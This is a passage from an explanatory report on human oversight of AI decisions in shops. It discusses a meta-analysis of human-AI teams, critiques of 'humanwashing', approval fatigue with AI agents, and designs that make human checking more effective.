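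The right test depends on what the shop would otherwise do. If the law or the shop's own rules require a person to decide, the experiment should compare the person and AI together with that person working alone. If the shop could use either, it should compare the combination with the better of the two. If the shop already runs an automated system and is thinking of adding a checker, the combination needs to beat only the AI alone, which is an easier test if people are better at the job.

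#### When the combination gained or lost

Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores vary and allow comparisons between different tasks. If scores on a test typically vary by about 10 points, a difference of −0.23 is a loss of about 2.3 points.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, compared with the best of the two | −0.23 |
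| The same, when people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (could be zero) |

In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, while people who are worse tend to reject good suggestions and accept bad ones. This fits the results for the reviews and the birds, but it remains a hypothesis.

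They explain the results for creative tasks by suggesting that these tasks often mix judgement with routine work. For example, an employee can decide what to offer in an apology to a customer and let the AI write the polite sentences. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. Their average result was positive, but with so few experiments it could easily have been due to chance.

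The experiments behind these averages differed greatly. The participants included doctors, students and people doing small paid tasks online, and researchers usually built their own test screens. Comparing the combination of people and AI with whichever scored better alone is also slightly unfair, because a lucky run by either raises the score to beat. This may exaggerate the average loss a little, but it is unlikely to explain the sharp difference between tasks where people were better and tasks where the AI was.

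#### What newer models change

The experiments in the meta-analysis predate most of the language models now used in shops. If AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, giving a person the final say may now lower performance in more places. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further in *Humanwashing*, inferring that improved models may lead to worse outcomes.

The meta-analysis does not support that inference. Letting people overrule an AI badly does more harm when the AI is better, but the combined result does not necessarily get worse. Suppose the AI that spots fake reviews improves from 73 to 90 percent, and people using it improve from 69 to 82 percent. They now fall 8 points short of the AI instead of 4, but they still catch more fake reviews than before. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from working with AI when it was better than they were, by 0.74 standard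 deviations on average.

In the more recent Taobao trial, AI-written drafts helped the weakest new agents but not the best. This fits the idea that the benefit depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. But the agents used the drafts to write replies, so the trial is closer to the creative tasks than to checking an AI's decision.

### Can a human checker excuse a bad system?

Some critics argue that requiring human oversight can make things worse even when the checker does no damage. In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, Green argued that oversight rules rest on the largely unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, requiring a human checker lets an agency adopt a flawed system while appearing responsible, and blame the checker when the system harms someone. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's conclusion that such policies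 "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

An experiment that compares an algorithm with and without a human checker can show an improvement even when adding the checker leads to more errors overall. Suppose an agency would never use an algorithm on its own if it wrongly refused 10 percent of applicants. The agency adds a clerk who fixes a tenth of those refusals, calls the result "human-reviewed" and puts the system into use. The clerk has cut the wrongful refusals to 9 percent, but without the clerk the agency would have kept its old procedure, which might have wrongly refused only 5 percent.

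Green's argument applies less directly to shops, because they do not usually need a human checker to get permission to use AI. It fits best where the law treats a decision differently because a person took part, as the EU does with its rule on "solely" automated decisions. Businesses have less room to avoid other rules by adding a person. The court order against Rite Aid applies whether or not employees help with the face recognition, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer although no employee had seen it. The argument is therefore a good reason to hold the business responsible for the result, but a weaker reason to remove the checker.

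Wilson and colleagues make a similar criticism of advertising. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that mentions a person to make an AI system look safe without explaining what that person does. They also object to the word "loop". In a control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back, but someone who asks a colleague to "keep me in the loop" only wants to be told what is happening. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest that an employee has control when the employee only receives information.

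Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether the person is there to train the system or to affect its decisions, what effect that person has, and what evidence supports the claim. These are sensible questions, and Presto's investors would have benefited from asking them, even though Presto hid its human workers rather than boasting about them. Wilson and colleagues are less convincing when they treat learning loops as having little to do with systems already used for consequential decisions. Amazon says it trains its checkout software on clips its reviewers have labelled, though a wrong grocery bill is less serious than an error in the medical and financial decisions they have in mind.

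### When approving becomes routine

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make people worse at overseeing them. An agent can take many steps in the time a person needs to understand one. It may also ask for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People are also more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own, because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

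Over time, people also lose skills they no longer use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when the machine fails. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents already take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code that passes its tests is correct.

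Mitchell and colleagues warn that bad approvals could then affect the AI. Suppose a tired shopkeeper approves 1,000 of an agent's purchases, and 50 are poor. If a developer uses the approvals as training data, the next version of the agent learns from 50 bad purchases marked as good. Someone who checks a sample more carefully could remove some of them, but only if there is a record of what the shopkeeper saw.

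This position paper draws together other people's research, much of it on programmers, students and writers. This evidence gives good reason to expect approval fatigue in shops but does not show how quickly it would develop there. A shopkeeper who approves four purchases a day has a much easier job than a programmer who supervises thousands of lines of new code.

The field studies also show that people sometimes resist software rather than comply too readily. The car-parts merchants overruled their software too often, and Zara's managers kept overruling theirs despite a successful pilot. In both cases, people were judging work they had long done themselves. Someone hired only to approve an agent's work has no old habits to defend and may be more likely to accept whatever it proposes.

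### Designs that make checking more useful

Vaccaro and colleagues found that a common remedy, showing people an explanation of the AI's answer or its level of confidence, made no significant difference on average. A shop shouldn't assume that adding an explanation on the screen will make its checkers more accurate.

Using the software's confidence to choose which answers people check can improve results. The checker in the opening example fixes 40 percent of wrong answers and spoils 3 percent of right ones, and made the results worse overall. If the same person checks only the 20 answers the software is least sure about, and these include 4 of the 5 errors, the checker fixes 1.6 errors and adds 0.48. The total falls from 5 to 3.88, with a fifth of the work. As with Amazon's receipts, the shop still needs to check a random sample of the other answers.

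Other changes follow from the studies of merchants and managers. A shop can let people supply facts the software lacks, as the spare-parts chain did, and show them last year's result beside this year's, as Zara did. For a few important decisions, it can also hide the AI's answer until the checker has given their own. That should reduce anchoring but takes more time, so it would suit checking an accusation of theft better than checking a coffee order.

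#### Fifteen seconds per answer

Two studies asked people what kind of oversight work they could do well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups with a background in computer science or psychology checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look for mistakes there, or to focus on borderline cases.

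The participants then designed their own screens on paper. They wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other checkers. The researchers turned these wishes into twelve design considerations but did not test whether the new screens helped people find more errors.

The three-month study of university tutors, described earlier, introduced six changes. A filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating. Being able to share conversations gave them a sense of community, which they valued. But Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't remove the tutors' doubts about their impact if corrections don't visibly change the system or help the people it affects.

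These studies address part of Mitchell and colleagues' criticism, because boredom and a lack of purpose are among the causes of careless approval. But neither study measured accuracy, and checkers who enjoy their work may still miss mistakes. A tutor who uses filters to pick the interesting conversations may also never open the dull ones where a student received a wrong answer. A manager could reduce this risk by adding a few random conversations to everyone's list.

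Mitchell and colleagues propose further measures, such as building in pauses at important steps, rotating people between tasks, training them to recognise fatigue, and keeping them in practice at the underlying job. A shop could test most of these cheaply by adding known errors that cannot reach a customer to the checkers' work, and comparing how many they catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

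### What carries over to shops

The findings on merchants and managers apply most easily to similar decisions, such as how much milk to order or when to reduce the price of sandwiches. But the people in the studies were trained staff who knew their products, so a new employee who overrules the software on a product with growing sales may lack the knowledge that made the merchants useful.

Whether Amazon's purchase reviewers improve results depends mainly on whether they are more accurate than the software on the clips they receive. The software may be more accurate than a person across all purchases but worse at telling which of two shoppers took a yogurt. In that case, the meta-analysis would support reviewing the uncertain clips but not every visit.

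The tutors' work resembles reviewing a service assistant's old conversations, which also means reading a lot of repetitive text after the event. It is less like taking over a drive-through order, where an employee has a few seconds and hears at once whether the customer is satisfied. That employee is likely to feel more time pressure than the tutors but have less doubt about whether a correction matters.

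Personalised recommendations are the hardest to compare with these experiments, because nearly all the experiments used tasks with a right answer, such as telling fake hotel reviews from real ones. There is no single right jumper to suggest to a customer, so a shop cannot calculate *f* and *w* for its suggestions. It would instead need a randomised comparison of customers' reactions, such as one Stitch Fix could run between boxes filled with and without a stylist.
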